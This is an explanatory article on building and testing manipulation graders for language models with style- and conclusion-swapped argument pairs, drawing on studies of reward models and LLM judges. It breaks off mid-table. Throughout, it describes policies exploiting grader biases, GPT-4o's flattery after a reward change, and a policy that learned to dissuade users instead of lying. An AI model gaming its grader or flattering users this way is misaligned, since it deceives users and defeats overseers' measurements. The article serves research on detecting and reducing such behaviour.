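# Training manipulation graders on swapped argument pairs, and what optimised policies can still exploit

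## Graders of manipulation and the pairs used to test them

A manipulation grader is a language model that reads a persuasive text and scores how manipulative it is. Developers use these scores to measure how a chatbot tries to influence people. They can also use them in training, to reduce another model's reward when it writes something manipulative. This second use needs more care because the model being trained will adapt to whatever changes the score, including features unrelated to manipulation, such as a flowery style or the side an argument takes on a political question. To check whether a grader responds to such features, a tester can swap the style or conclusion of an argument, keep the rest the same, and see whether the score changes.

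### How a score becomes a training signal

Researchers call the model under training the policy. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the policy receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals are used to rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The update uses only the rating, so it reinforces a response that scored well because of a quirk in the grader as strongly as one that scored equally well because it was honest.

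In the simplest case the reward has two parts:

r = B − λM

Here B is the policy's task reward, which might measure how far the policy shifts a reader's belief. M is the grader's manipulation score, and λ is a weight that the developers choose. The subtracted term, λM, is the manipulation penalty.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models with a penalty of roughly this form. The models played the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and had three turns to convince a language-model juror that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the shift in the juror's belief plus a small bonus for correct formatting, minus 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that a judge model detected, from a list of 11 that included fabricated evidence and threats. Without the penalty,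 training against a stubborn juror raised the number of fabricated claims per trial from about one to more than six. With it, 200 steps of training cut the average number of forbidden strategies by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger, though persuasiveness grew much less.

So adjusting the penalty changes the policy's behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the judge was fair. Doctoral students who reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials agreed with 95% of them (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81), but they could see the verdicts while reviewing, which tends to raise agreement. The policy also argued for conviction in every trial, so the data cannot be used to test whether the judge flags one side more readily than the other.

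Such a bias matters because a policy can exploit it. Suppose M is the sum of m, for the manipulation really present, and b, for some irrelevant cue. (A cue is any feature of an argument that can move the score, such as tone, length, confidence or the side taken.) The reward is then B − λm − λb, and the policy can raise it by reducing either m or b. Reducing m often makes the argument less persuasive, since an invented deadline may well persuade people, but reducing b may not. The policy will therefore probably change its tone before it drops the deadline. If the cue is the side taken, the policy will probably drift towards the favoured side wherever it has a choice.

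Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes, so OpenAI is tentative about the cause, but its best guess is that together they weakened an older signal that had been limiting the flattery.

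In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested how bias in preference labels affects a trained policy. They flipped a growing share of the unstereotypical labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. They then fitted reward models, which predict the preferred response, and used each to select the examples for training a policy. With ordinary neural reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotyped job recommendations from the policy, and also to more stereotyped film recommendations, which the training had not covered. The policy picked up much less of the bias when the reward combined separate scores on written criteria. The training covered only career advice, so applying these results to manipulation graders is an inference. The results may also understate the problem, because the reward models chose from fixed sets of responses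 and the policy could not search for new ones.

A grader can also miss manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on feedback from simulated users and used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In a ticket-booking task, the filter stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

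### What counts as manipulation

A grader needs a definition of manipulation, whether its developers write one into its instructions or leave it to the people who label its training data. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) give a usable one in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. In their definition, rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up when the reader examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the reader's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. The distinction depends on the method, so an honest argument may be forceful, one-sided or mistaken. A manipulative argument may defend a true conclusion and, as Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *But what is your honest answer?*, may even be accurate throughout.

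Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, reviews the main candidates and describes problems with each. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, nagging and guilt trips are hard to include, since their targets usually know what is happening. Defining it as trickery covers gaslighting but may exclude peer pressure, while defining it as pressure short of coercion covers peer pressure but excludes quiet misdirection. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

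Empirical researchers also define manipulation differently, and their definitions affect the scores. Akbulut and colleagues have a judge model look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Wei and colleagues include appeals to fear and guilt, and time pressure, in their list of 31 acceptable strategies. A sentence about children breathing diesel fumes could therefore lower a policy's reward under the first scheme but not the second. Calling a grader biased requires first specifying which definition it should follow.

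Manipulation can also be judged by its method or by its effect. The European Union's AI Act leans towards effect because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, it prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. In that team's public policy experiments, a model instructed to manipulate used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its responses, against 8.8% for a model given only a hidden goal, yet the two did not differ significantly in their effect on participants. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. They applied prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or persuasion to conversations with 1,035 people, and the results did not track how far those people's beliefs had moved. A manipulation grader therefore scores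 the method, and a high score does not predict that the text will work.

Even with a definition, people disagree about single cases. When Eshuijs and colleagues asked three annotators per question to rank responses by manipulativeness, agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The aggregate results were much clearer. Within the nine categories of manipulation kept after validation, annotators rated a model's responses under manipulative instructions as more manipulative than its ordinary responses 92% of the time. Swapped pairs avoid part of this difficulty because people only have to judge that two versions of an argument are equally manipulative, not how manipulative they are.

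### From comparisons to scores

Some graders return a number directly; the judges in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues marked responses from 0 to 10. Others learn from comparisons, in which a person or a model picks one of two responses. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a score R on an unbounded scale, and sets the probability that a judge picks a over b at

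P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. For a manipulation grader, "preferred" becomes "judged more manipulative". σ can also convert the raw score of a single text into a mark between 0 and 1.

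Because only differences within a pair count, any cue that raises one response's score and not the other's will tilt the predicted choice. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for general preference models, which judge overall quality. They rewrote responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and compared the models' choices with those of people. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. *BiasScope* (2026) adds further cues, such as emotional tone and authoritative phrases like "studies show". None of these findings comes from a manipulation grader, but developers build manipulation graders from the same kind of model, and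 emotional tone is more relevant to manipulation than to most other things graders judge.

### An example with buses

Suppose a city is considering replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and a grader scores short arguments about the plan from 0 (honest) to 1 (manipulative). The example and its numbers are invented. The plain argument for replacement cites fuel savings and cleaner air along the routes. The plain argument against is equally well supported and cites the purchase price and the cost of charging depots. The ornate versions make the same points in the style of a civic speech. The last text adds one sentence to the plain argument for replacement, falsely claiming that the manufacturer's offer ends on Friday.

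| Argument | Manipulation score |
|---|---|
| Plain, for replacement | 0.20 |
| Plain, against replacement | 0.35 |
| Ornate, for replacement | 0.30 |
| Ornate, against replacement | 0.45 |
| Plain, for replacement, with a false deadline | 0.80 |

The false deadline makes a good test because it is both a trick and a form of pressure, and rival definitions of manipulation cover it. Akbulut and colleagues list false urgency, and Eshuijs and colleagues have a category for manufactured scarcity. Wei and colleagues allow time pressure in itself, but an invented date would still count as false information under their rules.

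A score gap is the difference between the grader's scores for the two members of a pair. The plain arguments for and against the plan form a conclusion-swapped pair, meaning that they use the same tactics and have equally strong support but argue opposite sides. Their gap is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. A good grader would produce a gap of zero, since neither text is more manipulative than the other, but this one scores the opposing argument 0.15 higher because it opposes the plan.

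The plain and ornate arguments for replacement form a style-swapped pair, meaning they have the same claims, evidence and conclusion and differ only in harmless wording. The gap between their scores is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and it should also be zero. Both gaps recur among the other honest texts (0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 and 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10), so the two biases add up in this grader, though they may not in a real one.

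Adding the false deadline produces a contrast pair, in which only one version uses a manipulative tactic. The gap here is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. No exact figure is correct, since the scale is a convention, but the gap should be much larger than any difference that a change of tone or side can produce. This check is needed because a grader that gave every text 0.50 would pass the other two by showing no bias, yet would be useless. Capable judges detect the contrast fairly well. In tests by Eshuijs and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored responses one at a time, and the chance that a manipulative response outscored an ordinary one averaged 0.893 across the nine categories.

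If the grader's marks are Bradley-Terry scores passed through σ, the gaps can also be converted into how often the grader would pick each argument as the more manipulative. Undoing σ turns 0.35 and 0.20 into raw scores of −0.62 and −1.39, which differ by 0.77, and σ(0.77) is 0.68. The grader would therefore pick the argument against replacement 68% of the time, while an unbiased grader would pick each argument half the time. The same calculation gives 94% for the false deadline, where a high figure is correct.

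The biases are smaller than the 0.60 that the false deadline adds to the score, but they can still reverse a ranking. If a milder manipulative tactic added only 0.20 to the plain argument for replacement, that text would score 0.40, below the 0.45 that the grader gives to an honest but ornate argument against replacement. Under the penalty λM, a policy that switches from ornate opposition to plain support reduces its penalty by 0.25λ without becoming more honest. Dropping the false deadline reduces the penalty by 0.60λ, but the policy loses whatever the deadline contributed to persuasion.

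One pair about buses proves little, so testers write a set of pairs, check that nothing else changed within each pair, and measure the grader's bias over the whole set. This measurement is called an audit. Developers can then train the grader on pairs of this kind until the gaps shrink, and optimise a policy against the retrained grader. The policy may write arguments quite unlike those in the pairs. Finally, the developers repeat the audit with the same pairs to learn whether the bias has gone. By then the pairs have served as a training target, which is a reason to distrust a good result, because a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it (Goodhart's law).

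## How swapped argument pairs are made, and what the grader should ignore

A score gap shows bias only if the two texts are equally manipulative. In the bus example, they are by definition. With real arguments, a language model usually writes the second version, and it may change the evidence, tactics or grammar along with the feature the tester wanted to change.

### Swapping the style

To make a style-swapped pair, a tester lists an argument's claims, evidence and conclusion, then asks a language model to rewrite the argument in another register, such as that of a civic speech, without changing anything else. Someone checks the result against the list. The wording of the request matters, because "make it more stirring" leaves the model free to add an emotional appeal, such as a description of a frightened child. It has much less room to do so if told to "use formal vocabulary and longer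 sentences, and add no claims or appeals". *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which measures how reward models respond to features such as length and sentiment, recommends repeating the process several times, reading the rewrites and refining the instruction each time.

Reading the rewrites catches large changes better than small ones. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews, it nearly always corrected the typos, whatever they had asked it to change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original plain argument for electric buses is full of typos, and that the grader scores it 0.26 because it has learned to associate sloppy text with manipulation. The ornate rewrite has clean spelling and scores 0.30. The ornate style added 0.10 and the corrected spelling took away 0.06, so the gap of 0.04 understates how strongly the grader reacts to ornate style.

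RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by rewriting twice. The model turns the original into an ornate version, then turns that version back into a plain one. The tester compares only the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling because both have been through the rewriter. If the new plain version scores 0.20, the gap is 0.10, which is the effect of the style alone.

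In symbols, let R be the score and let Re(y, w) be the rewrite of text y in which the feature is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For a plain original y, the single-rewrite gap is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

and the RATE gap is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

If the original is ornate, the tester rewrites it in a plain style, then rewrites the plain version in an ornate style. The average RATE gap over many texts estimates how much the feature changes the score.

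Reber and colleagues tried this in a case where the true effect should be zero. They put typos only into film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the initial vowel affected a reward model's score. One misspelt review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 when rewritten again to begin with a vowel. A single rewrite would therefore suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the share of misspelt words grew, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. Both rewrites of 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

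RATE makes two assumptions that are hard to meet when grading manipulation. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this, but a model that writes a stirring speech may well add an appeal to fear, and may remove it when rewriting the speech in plain prose. RATE then counts the appeal as part of the style's effect. The second assumption is that accidental changes affect the score independently of the feature under test. Strictly speaking, this fails for scores that the function σ restricts to between 0 and 1, so it is better to apply RATE to a grader's raw scores. (The round numbers above ignore this.) The errors also cancel only on average, so a single pair may still contain an accidental change, which matters when developers use individual pairs to train the grader.

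Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make their pairs for general preference models, and their examples show how easily an edit meant to change only style can also change content. Their example for length starts with a sentence about exercise, heart health, muscles and stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and falling cortisol. A grader that scored the two differently might be responding to the extra claims rather than the length.

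They had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature and used the majority vote as the standard, rather than assuming that the two versions deserved a tie. This made a large difference for lists. Reward models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, which would look like a severe bias if a tie were correct, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases because people mostly preferred the lists too. The equivalent for a manipulation grader would be to ask people whether the two versions are equally manipulative before setting the correct gap at zero.

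### Swapping the conclusion

A rewriter can reverse a conclusion in a few words but keep the support for the old one. In the data of Reber and colleagues, one reviewer explains giving a film a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness, then calls it the worst. GPT-4o's positive version calls the film the best but still gives it a 2. An argument that lists the savings from electric buses and then recommends keeping the diesel fleet would have the same flaw. Rewriting twice does not fix this, because the reversal itself causes it.

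The tester therefore has to write a new case for the other side and match it to the first. Both arguments should use the same tactics, and the simplest choice is to use no manipulative ones. They should make the same number of points, all true and supported by comparable evidence, so if one argument cites a figure, the other should too. They should also match in length, register and confidence, and neither should leave out a fact that would overturn it. An equal score is the right answer only when all these conditions are met, and whether they can be met depends on the topic.

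The bus example is an easy case because both sides have real points and a council could reasonably decide either way. A tester can give each side two true points, each with a figure. If the grader then scores one side higher, it is responding to which side is being argued.

The argument that smoking causes lung cancer, a settled fact, can cite decades of studies. An equally confident argument against it has to invent evidence, or cite a few smokers who reached ninety and omit the rest. Either way it misrepresents the facts, so it should score higher for manipulation. A sincere but mistaken person could deny the link without trickery, but that argument would have much weaker support, so the pair would still fail the matching rules. Demanding equal scores here would teach the grader to overlook fabricated evidence.

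True but counterintuitive claims are harder to use in swapped pairs. For example, in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. The argument for this is a short calculation: 23 people form 253 pairs, and the chance of at least one match is about 51%. The argument against is that 23 birthdays cover only a small part of the year, which sounds sensible and involves no trick, but is wrong. Because the two sides are not equally well supported, the tester cannot tell from the pair how large the gap in the grader's scores should be. The grader may still be biased, though, if it takes a surprising conclusion as a sign of manipulation. One way to test for this is to change the question so that both answers are true. A shared birthday is more likely than not for 23 people, and less likely than not for 10 people (about 12%). The same calculation supports both statements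 and only the first is surprising, so a gap here would be evidence of this bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) draws a similar line for the company's chatbot, which should be accurate on every topic and represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Deciding which topics lack consensus is harder. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs subjects that play similar roles on the two sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. This is a reasonable way to ask a model for comparable treatment, but it does not ensure that the evidence is equally strong on both sides. Two presidents have different records, so an honest criticism of one may be better founded than an honest criticism of the other.

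Human ratings offer another check. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defines a neutral answer as one that wins high and balanced approval from people on opposing sides. In a study with 7,434 participants and 20 issues, he found that answers can win approval from both sides even when they disagree sharply on the issue. A tester could similarly keep a conclusion-swapped pair only if people on both sides agree that each argument is a fair case for its conclusion.

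### Form and content in legal arguments

Courts provide many questions on which competent people disagree. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each party. Twenty judge models, some of them the same model at different reasoning levels, then decided the cases, each time reading one argument per side from different advocates. Because the advocates switched sides at random, each would win half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the advocacy.

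None of the judges did. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to about 70% of the time, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time. Each judge also significantly favoured one party, whoever argued for it, in between 6 and 14 of the 15 cases. Such a preference may be a considered view of the law, so it is not in itself a bias.

The order of presentation should not affect the grade. In trials between the advocates with the widest gap in success, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. This changed the outcome in 11% of trials for the most consistent judge and 58% for the least consistent. A grader that reads both members of a pair together therefore needs to see them in both orders.

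They also tested whether legal content or rhetorical form persuaded the judges. In one version of the experiment, the advocates received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they lacked good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. Judges became less sensitive to the choice of advocate in 14 of 20 set-ups, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant. When an advocate with the summary faced the same advocate without it, the one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though only one result was significant on its own. Judges were also mostly more persuadable on American cases, where models probably know the law best, than on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis conclude that content plays some part, but cannot say how large a part compared with form.

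The judges in this study were deciding who should win, and a better legal point ought to influence that decision. A manipulation grader answers a different question, so the percentages do not carry over, but the difficulty of separating form from content probably does. People find it hard too. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments for persuasiveness agreed on only 100 of them, so it is risky to let one person certify that two arguments have equally strong support. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raises LLM judges' scores for wrong answers to maths problems, where form plainly should not count.

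### When a tactic passes for style

The most damaging mistake in building the pairs is to treat a manipulative tactic as a change in style. Suppose a tester asks for a "more urgent" version of the plain argument for electric buses, and the rewriter adds the false Friday deadline. The tester mistakes this for a change in tone and adds the two texts to the set as a style-swapped pair. The table compares the grader from the earlier example with a useless grader that scores every text 0.30.

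| Pair | Correct gap | Gap the mistaken tester expects | Earlier grader | Grader that always gives 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, for and against | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Plain and ornate, both for | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Plain for, without and with the false deadline | Large | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The mistaken tester would rate the useless grader as perfect because it passes every swap test, even though it detects nothing. The earlier grader would rate poorly, mainly because of the deadline pair, which accounts for 0.60 of its total gap of 0.85 and is the one pair where it is right. Developers who then trained it to close its gaps would mostly be training it to overlook false deadlines.

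Comparing the claims in the two versions prevents this mistake. The Friday deadline is a factual claim that appears in only one version, so the pair is not a style swap. Comparing claims does not help with tactics that add none, such as urging the reader to act before it is too late. How to label such a line depends on which definition of manipulation the grader is meant to follow. A tester has to settle that before labelling anything, and it is probably wise to leave out pairs that remain doubtful.

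Contrast pairs provide the other safeguard. If the tester labels the deadline correctly and requires a large gap between the two scores, the grader that always gives 0.30 fails. But the manipulative text is one sentence longer than the honest one, so a grader that only penalised extra sentences would pass. Adding a harmless sentence to the honest text, such as "The manufacturer presented its offer on Friday", evens out the length and most of the vocabulary.

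It also helps to add the deadline to all four versions of the bus argument (plain and ornate, for and against). That makes eight texts, which form four style-swapped pairs, four conclusion-swapped pairs and four contrast pairs. A fair grader gives the two ornate texts with the deadline the same score, because they are equally manipulative, and scores both much higher than the ornate texts without it. The full set can also expose a grader that detects the deadline in plain prose but not in ornate prose, or only on the side it is biased against.

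One of the legal judges resembled the useless grader. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small model, made the decisions that depended least on the choice of advocate. This isn't good evidence of independence, because the model also changed 58% of its decisions when the order was reversed. When Suttle and Lillis showed it a single argument against its initial view, it switched sides in roughly four trials out of five. They suspect that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

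### Paired Prompts, a test of policies

Anthropic's Paired Prompts method, the best-known political test built on pairs, examines the model that writes the arguments. A tester asks a chatbot for help with a contested topic from two opposing perspectives, for example by requesting one essay that defends Republican health policy and another that defends the Democrats'. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses on even-handedness (whether both requests received similarly helpful answers), opposing perspectives (how far each answer acknowledges the other side) and refusals (how many requests the chatbot would not carry out).

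To judge even-handedness, the grader reads both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The instructions in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's published code and data, treat emotional resonance and rhetorical devices as strengths of an argument. A manipulation grader might penalise some of the same passages, so two answers can pass this test and be equally manipulative.

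In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. On the same public pairs, Phan and colleagues measured 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5 and 53% for Grok 4.3. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on these pairs. It scored 82.0% as released and 49.8% after training on politically slanted articles. The teams used different graders, so small differences between their figures mean little.

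A policy can look balanced for the wrong reason, as the grader that always gives 0.30 does. Phan and colleagues point out that a chatbot that hedges on every political question treats both sides alike but helps neither, so they measure helpfulness separately from balance of rhetoric. When they tried Anthropic's even-handedness instructions on Claude models, balance rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount. Anthropic's separate counts of refusals and hedging serve a similar purpose.

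Anthropic cautions that its topics come mainly from current American politics, that each test covers a single reply, and that the models ran with different settings and system prompts. It also notes that another measure of bias might give quite different results. Stray's measure, which is based on the approval of people on both sides, does. By that measure, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, and only Grok's do not.

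The test also depends on its grader being fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Most pairs are even-handed, though, so two graders would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55 with GPT-5 and 0.76 with Opus. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side received a visibly better argument, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Harris and colleagues used one Claude model to write the training articles and another to grade the results, and they note that the grader may have favoured a related model's writing style.

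Agreement between graders cannot expose a bias that they share. If Claude and GPT-5 both rated arguments for one party as slightly more convincing than they were, they would agree with each other and misjudge the same pairs. The Paired Prompts data cannot isolate such a bias, because the chatbots wrote the answers freely and nobody matched them for tactics or support. A grader's preference for one answer may therefore come from the chatbot's bias or the grader's own. Isolating the grader's bias requires conclusion-swapped pairs that people have already matched, so that any remaining preference must come from the grader.

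## Adding swapped pairs to the grader's training data

A swapped pair that exposes a grader's bias can also help remove it. Developers add the pair to the grader's training data, labelled with the correct comparison between the two texts, and training adjusts the scores to fit. Adding altered copies of examples to a training set, with suitable labels, is called counterfactual data augmentation. Researchers have tried it mainly on reward models and general LLM judges, where a high score means a good answer rather than a manipulative one.

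### What each label teaches

An altered answer can be better than the original, worse, or equally good. The label turns this into a target p for the Bradley-Terry probability that the altered answer wins: 1 for better, 0 for worse and 0.5 for a tie. If Δ is the altered answer's raw score minus the original's, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

−[p log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)].

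The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − p, and it determines how strongly each training step changes the gap. With a tie label (p = 0.5), the slope is zero when the scores are equal. The plain arguments for and against electric buses had a raw gap of 0.77, so a tie label would give a slope of 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Training would narrow the gap, and the slope would shrink toward zero as the gap closed.

With a "better" or "worse" label, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores, though more and more slowly, because the slope of the loss never reaches zero. If the label is "worse", the slope is 0.5 when the scores are equal and still 0.05 when the altered answer is 3 points behind.

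Tied pairs train the grader to ignore whatever differs between the two texts, while ordered pairs, in which one answer is better, train it to respond to the difference. The grader needs both, because training only on ties could lead it to give every text the same score, and training only on ordered pairs could lead it to reward any cue that tends to accompany the better answer, such as length.

### Upgraded, degraded and tied answers

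*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of pair in a method called Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling). The method starts with about 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that records which answer in each pair is preferred. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality. For a request for a table of causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

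The same model then rewrites answers, changing one attribute at a time. It improves that attribute in the answer that lost the original comparison or worsens it in the answer that won, and the rewrite is meant to leave everything else unchanged. For example, removing the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat makes the answer less complete. An improved answer ranks above its original, and a worsened one ranks below.

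Srivastava and colleagues create the tied pairs without rewriting any answers. They take two answers to the same question and pair them with an unrelated question. For example, two answers about global warming are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread, so the correct label is a tie, even if one answer is longer or better formatted. If the reward model still rates one higher, its rating depends on something other than how well the answer serves the question.

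The complete loss is

L = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (α/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The first sum covers the ordered pairs, where Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. The second covers the ties, weighted by α, which was 1 in the experiments. Each tied pair adds least to this loss when its two scores are equal. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the tie term has the opposite sign, which would reward the model for driving tied scores apart. This appears to be a misprint, since Srivastava and colleagues describe the term as bringing the scores together.

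Crome develops the method in *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which moved answers between questions without rewriting them. RRM labelled an answer to the question asked as better than an answer to a different question, and labelled two off-topic answers as a tie. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers, from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The ties contributed little. Policies trained using reward models with and without them won 52.5% and 51.7% of comparisons against GPT-4, after adjustment for length. RRM's ordered pairs are also rather easy to rank, because an off-topic answer is usually obvious, whereas Crome's degraded answers stay on topic and are worse in only one intended respect.

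Srivastava and colleagues compared the two methods with an ordinary reward model, building all three on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by the versions that read both answers together. The last column is for reWordBench, a version of RewardBench with mostly harmless changes to the questions and answers, such as extra quotation marks, typos and paraphrases. The reWordBench data was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description.

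| Reward model | UltraFeedback pairs kept out of training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

The scores in the first column hardly vary, so a developer who tested the models only on familiar kinds of data would have seen no benefit from either method. Crome's advantage appears when the texts change. It did better than the other two models on 21 of reWordBench's 23 kinds of change, without having trained on them. The gains were less consistent for models that score each answer separately, as a Bradley-Terry grader does. Among these models, Crome scored 85.5% on RewardBench against RRM's 83.5%, but 65.8% on the hard chat questions against RRM's 69.2%.

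They also tested Crome by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared Crome's picks with an ordinary reward model's. With 4 answers to choose from, it preferred Crome's pick in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%, and called the rest ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about two-thirds of the cases that weren't ties in both tests, so its lead in percentage points grew mainly because there were fewer ties.

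On prompts that tried to elicit harmful content, choosing from more answers made the results worse under every reward model. As the number of answers grew from 2 to 32, the share of harmful picks rose less under Crome (from 32% to 39%) than under the ordinary model (from 33% to 42%).

### Irrelevant questions or paraphrases

Another way to make a tied pair is to paraphrase an answer and label the two versions equal. Srivastava and colleagues tried this but preferred irrelevant questions, partly because paraphrasing may accidentally change the content and doesn't produce the kinds of variation found in real answers.

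The researchers also wanted to cancel the side effects of their upgrades. A clearer answer is often longer, so a model trained on upgraded answers may learn to reward length. Placing the same two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie teaches the model not to reward length itself, which paraphrasing other answers would not do.

Every version trained with tied pairs did better than one trained only on upgrades and degradations. Ties made with irrelevant questions gave the best results on RewardBench, but a third method did best on reWordBench. That method gave the losing answer the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style. The resulting ties are much closer to style-swapped pairs, and reWordBench is the more relevant test if scores should ignore harmless changes. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the rewritten content did not always match the winner's.

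They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in what the reward model learns grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. One condition is that irrelevant features stay fixed when someone edits a relevant one. The example of length and clarity violates this, so the benchmark results are better evidence for Crome than the proof.

### Labelling the altered answer as worse

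Bharadwaj and colleagues used ordered labels to reduce the five biases they had measured, which favoured length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first looked for the source of these biases in their four reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The models seem to have exaggerated such tendencies. On the test pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

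To correct a bias, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. In the new pair, the original winner was ranked above this altered loser. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary examples for lists and jargon, and trained the reward models further.

They then repeated their comparison with human votes. Team members cast the votes on vagueness, which required technical knowledge. Miscalibration, or disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The average gap between the models' skew (how often they pick the answer with the feature) and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores barely changed.

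The averages conceal large differences between features. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
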